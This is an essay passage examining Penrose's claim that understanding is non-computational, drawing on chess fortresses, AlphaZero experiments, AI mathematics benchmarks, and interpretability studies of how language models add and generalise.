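If understanding lets people do something no computer can, a suitable test should reveal the difference. Penrose thought William Hartston and David Norwood's chess problems already provided such a test. He said the problems separated people from computers almost completely, and he printed a position from them in *Shadows of the Mind*.

Black is ahead in that position by two rooks and a bishop, but none of Black's pieces can get through the wall of pawns that crosses the board. White can draw by moving the king back and forth behind the wall. Deep Thought, the strongest chess computer of its day, played White and captured a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall and left White with a lost game. According to the review of the book in Plus Magazine, the machine could look many moves ahead but had no concept of a barrier.

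It's hard to say how well such problems separated people from machines. *You still can't beat the brain* (Jackson, 1994) describes what seems to be the same test. It had eight problems, four that suited a search through possible moves and four that suited less formal methods. A correct answer scored minus 1 in the first group and plus 1 in the second. Jackson reports that every machine scored minus 6 or below and every person minus 5 or above. These scores don't fit that scheme, under which the lowest possible score is minus 4. Even on some other scale, a gap of one point is small.

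### A fortress on the light squares

In chess, a *fortress* is a position that the stronger side can't break into. In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published one that Penrose had composed. Besides the kings, White has only four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns.

White still draws. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are jammed together on one side of the board and can't move. Black's three bishops can move, but only on dark squares, so they can never attack White's king and pawns, which all stand on light squares. White can keep moving the king between light squares until the game is drawn by rule. White must avoid capturing a rook, which would free Black's other pieces, and must leave one advanced pawn where it is, because it guards the only square Black's king could escape to.

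Someone who sees this can deal with other positions too. They can tell that a fourth bishop on the dark squares would make no difference, but that one on the light squares might, since it could attack the pawns. Similarly, someone who understands the digit-sum test can tell that it will work for 3 and fail for 7.

The engines of the time misjudged the position. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that the programs Fritz 13 and Houdini rated Black as ahead by the equivalent of 31.72 and 24.91 pawns. But Frederic Friedel, who wrote the article, wasn't impressed by the puzzle. He expected an engine playing White to hold the draw easily, whatever score it gave, though he hadn't tried this with older programs. He preferred a study he had published in 1992, in which White has to give up even more material to draw. He said engines choose the wrong plan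 in that study and lose.

A contributor to *Penrose Puzzle*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, explains how an engine can misjudge a fortress and still defend it. Most moves that break the fortress lose quickly, so the engine's search rejects them. Programmers could add a way of recognising fortresses, but the extra calculation would slow the engine too much to justify the occasional benefit. An engine may therefore play every move correctly because the alternatives fail, without representing why the position is safe.

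Some engines have since done better. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, gave up its queen to set up a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish's queen and rooks could not break through, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match. According to the magazine, people can readily see what Stockfish missed.

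### Can a program learn to judge a fortress?

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested it on 53 positions, including two by Penrose, many variations on them, and other fortresses. AlphaZero didn't have to find a move. It had to say whether the position was a win, a draw or a loss. They used a smaller, weaker version of AlphaZero for this experiment and trained it in several ways:

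| Training | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary games against itself | 3.64% |
| Games that could also start from the test positions | 96.23% |
| Games that could start from some of the positions, tested on the rest | 88.24% |
| Games that could start from one Penrose position, tested on the other | 11.76% |

AlphaZero was not given the answers but found them by playing the positions out. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that nothing about these puzzles is incomputable, and that the difficulty lies in handling positions unlike those met in training. This seems right, and it means the chess problems are not evidence for non-computational understanding.

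In the last two rows, AlphaZero did well on new positions when it had trained on a random selection from the same set, which contained many close relatives of them. It did badly when it had trained on one of Penrose's ideas and was tested on the other, much as Skemp's visitor to the town might learn one neighbourhood well and find this little help in the next. The percentage in the last row suggests that the researchers included the variations on each position.

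The researchers also tested a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, on slightly altered positions. It correctly judged the 2017 position a draw when Black had one bishop, but gave the wrong verdict when Black had two. Anyone who had noticed the colours of the squares would give the same answer in both cases. Stockfish's verdict seemed to depend on how much material Black had, which has nothing to do with why White is safe.

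Material is an especially poor guide in some variations on the other Penrose position, which is also a draw. White wins if we remove one of Black's bishops but loses if we remove a different one, because that bishop was blocking in Black's own king. Pairs like this are a good test of whether a player, human or program, understands the reason or only follows a rule of thumb.

AlphaZero's weakness could also come partly from playing in only one style. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of AlphaZero players and rewarded all but one of them for reaching different kinds of position from their teammates. The team solved more puzzles than AlphaZero alone. Different players found different solutions, and the researchers had some success choosing between them without knowing the answer. An ordinary computational method thus reduced a failure that had once looked like a lack of insight.

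### Machine mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is closer to Penrose's own argument, and AI systems have improved at it very quickly. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test them. When its hardest group, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only one that no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer be used to tell the best systems apart.

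FrontierMath mostly checks final answers. A system, like a pupil, could reach the right answer by a bad argument, so a high score is weak evidence that the system could explain its answers.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI went beyond final answers and released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web reports that they include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. Many of them come with proofs in Lean, the proof-checking system that Carneiro's checker was written for. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

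A Lean proof gives very strong assurance that a theorem follows from Lean's axioms, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. When a manuscript has no Lean proof, mathematicians must read the argument and judge it, as they did with Kempe's proof about map colouring.

A flawless proof doesn't establish that its producer knows why the steps work. A program that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually prove each of these theorems without understanding any of them. But it would take far too long to prove even one, so OpenAI's model must have some way of choosing promising steps. Avigad counts this kind of guidance as part of understanding, so the manuscripts are evidence of one important ability. They are weaker evidence of the others, such as identifying the step that matters, recognizing which assumption a proof could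 do without, and finding the flaw in a similar argument that fails.

The manuscripts don't refute Penrose's Gödelian argument. A formal system can, by definition, prove any theorem that has a Lean proof, and Penrose never denied that formal systems can prove difficult theorems. He claims that for any formal system people trust, they can see the truth of a statement that the system can't prove. But the manuscripts make it harder to argue that computers can't do creative mathematics because they lack understanding. If a machine can find new proofs without understanding, finding them isn't the sign of understanding that many people took it to be.

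### Defining a concept and using it

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a gap between what language models can explain and what they can do. They started from the premise that a few well-chosen questions can test whether a person understands a concept, without covering every use of it, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it may answer the same questions correctly and still lack the concept.

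Researchers tested seven AI models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept. On a scale from 0 for no failures to 1 for doing no better than chance, the failure rate was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of the concept and 0.40 for both producing and editing examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but when asked to complete a poem, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

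These models could explain a concept but not use it, which would puzzle us in a person. Skemp's pupils had the opposite problem of using rules they couldn't explain. The result supports Hills's view that reciting an explanation is only one of several abilities, and it shows why a fluent account of the digit-sum test should not persuade us by itself.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show that language models in general can't apply what they define. A failure rate measured on GPT-4o is very weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. The argument about examinations is less dated than the failure rates, because a newer model that passes the same questions might have acquired the concepts, or it might have gaps that nobody has thought to test for.

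### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by examining how a model reaches its answers. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59.

They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out its last digit exactly, using the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together, these determine the answer. For example, if the estimate is somewhere from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

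When asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. This correctly explains why the answer is 95, but it doesn't describe what the model did. The model had presumably learned to add from one part of its training and to describe addition from another, since its training text is full of people's explanations.

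When a system explains its answer, the explanation can be mathematically false, or it can be true but play no part in producing the answer. Claude's explanation in this example failed in the second way. On the ability view, a person has to treat the reason *as* the reason by drawing conclusions from it, but here the model drew its conclusion from something else.

We should be careful about holding this mismatch between method and explanation against the model, because it is also common when people do simple addition. People who see 4 + 3 add the digits without meaning to, and can't say how they do it. A mathematician who can explain carrying may simply remember that 6 + 9 is 15. The firefighter who ordered his crew out couldn't give his reasons either. The mismatch would be more worrying in a long proof, where we expect the stated reasons to be the ones that led to the result.

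### Finding a rule inside a network

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) traced a whole rule in a much smaller network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained the network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves 37. The training data contained the answers for 30% of all possible pairs. The network soon memorised these but did badly on the rest until much later in training, when it began to get those right too.

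Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The network had come to treat each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours. To add two numbers, it combined their angles using facts from trigonometry such as:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A full turn of the clock returns you to the start, so adding angles discards multiples of 113. The network used several clocks that turned at different speeds, and together they singled out the right answer. When the researchers removed everything else from the relevant calculations, the network still gave correct answers.

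This counts against one of Bishop's claims about neural networks. He says that a trained network has no internal representation of the relationships between the examples it learned from, and that such networks suit problems resembling curve-fitting. The clocks do represent how all 113 numbers are related, and the network uses smooth geometry to follow an exact rule about whole numbers. Bishop's wider claim, that no computation understands anything, rests on the Chinese room argument and not on how networks store what they learn.

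Early in training, the network was something like a table of answers, similar to Block's machine with a stored reply for every conversation. Later it had one mechanism that covered every pair. Its answers on new pairs suggest this change, but only examining its internals shows what the mechanism is.

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose using discoveries of this kind as signs of understanding. They distinguish three levels:

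- *Conceptual understanding*: the model has an internal feature that connects the different forms in which something appears, such as a city's name in several languages and descriptions of its landmarks.
- *State-of-the-world understanding*: the model connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes, such as where the pieces are after each move in a game.
- *Principled understanding*: the model stops relying on a collection of memorised facts and uses a compact mechanism that connects them.

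Nanda's network seems to meet the third condition for its one task. Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that this makes models like people. They stress that a model often runs several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, some of them crude, as Claude did when adding 36 and 59. They are more interested in how these unfamiliar systems work than in a yes-or-no answer about whether the systems understand.

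This proposal is sensible, and it solves a problem for the ability view. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove judged understanding by performance alone, so they had trouble excluding an enormous lookup table, which internal indicators exclude directly.

A system with "principled understanding" may still not understand why its rule works. Nanda's network has a general rule for adding remainders, but it can't explain the rule, defend it or adapt it to division by 97 without more training. The people who studied the network know why the rule gives the right answer, but nothing in the network represents that reason. The network is like a pupil who can apply the digit-sum test to any number without knowing why the test works.

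The same methods could test whether a language model uses the reason it gives for a rule. Suppose a model explains the test for divisibility by 9 and then works out the test for 99. Both tests work because each place value is one more than a multiple of the divisor, using base 10 for 9 and base 100 for 99. Researchers could look for an internal representation of this shared fact, check whether the model uses it in both tasks, and then interfere with it. If the explanation and the new test both went wrong in related ways, the model would be using the fact as its reason. If only the explanation changed, it would be a recitation. This experiment would give much better evidence of understanding than either answer alone.

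### A workspace for reasons

None of these studies concerns consciousness. In July 2026, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported a finding that comes closer to it, a "global workspace" in an AI model.

The phrase comes from a theory of human consciousness by the psychologist Bernard Baars, who was also one of Penrose's nine critics in 1996. On this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it. Baars held that we are conscious of the information in this workspace.

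If a model had a workspace, the information in it would be available for many purposes, such as drawing conclusions, answering questions and choosing what to do next. This is close to Block's definition of access-consciousness and to the special region of memory that McCarthy proposed for his program. Claude evidently could not report how it found the last digit of 36 + 59 in this way. Researchers could therefore ask whether a given reason is in the workspace, where the model can explain it and apply it elsewhere, or only in a process that produces the answer.

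This doesn't show that such a model has experiences. A workspace is a way of sharing information, and on Block's distinction a system can do that without experience. Someone who accepts Baars's theory as a complete account of consciousness will think that a model with the right kind of workspace is conscious. Someone who thinks that experience depends on biology, or on Penrose's undiscovered physics, will think that the model has the function but not the experience. Both can accept the finding, so it doesn't settle which of them is right.

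The evidence from AI systems doesn't directly support or refute Bourget's phenomenal theory of grasping. He could accept that a model has access to its reasons and still deny that it grasps them. But he would then need to explain what experience adds for a system that already uses those reasons in every way we can test.

### Penrose on language models

Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* includes an imaginary conversation between an engineer and a brilliant mathematical robot. In 1996 he explained that he had made the robot fluent only for the sake of argument, and that he did not believe a robot controlled by computation could manage such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". Language models now produce such dialogue routinely, so he was wrong about that, though he could still hold that careful enough questions would reveal their lack of understanding.

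Penrose has not changed his conclusion. The Nautilus article *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017) reports his view that computers, for all their calculating power, lack any understanding of what they are doing. In interviews since language models became popular, he has objected to the name "artificial intelligence". He argues that intelligence requires consciousness and that these systems are not conscious.

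If this is a point about the word "intelligence", it implies nothing about what the systems will be able to do, so no achievement of theirs could count against it. But Penrose has always meant more than that. He wrote in 1996 that we would need non-computational physics even to *simulate* the actions of a conscious being, which implies that people do something no computer ever will. This is a bolder position than Searle's, since Searle accepted that a computer could reproduce everything a person does.

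Penrose argues that human understanding can do something no program can, and the best reply is to ask what that is. Judging chess fortresses, conversing fluently and doing original mathematics have each looked like candidates, but programs have made great progress on all three. Their remaining failures don't look like the one that Gödel's theorem predicts. AlphaZero misjudged a fortress because it had encountered few like it, and GPT-4o chose a word that didn't rhyme. Many programs don't make these mistakes, so a limit on all programs can't explain them.

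Penrose can consistently answer that the limit concerns what mathematicians could see in principle, so no finite list of achievements by language models could refute the Gödelian argument. But then he can't use the models' mistakes as evidence for it either. No single Π1-sentence could show the limit, because for any true sentence there is a program that proves it by taking it as an axiom. Penrose would have to show that people can keep finding true Π1-sentences without error, and that no single program could prove them all. The only reason to believe this is the argument that his critics dispute.
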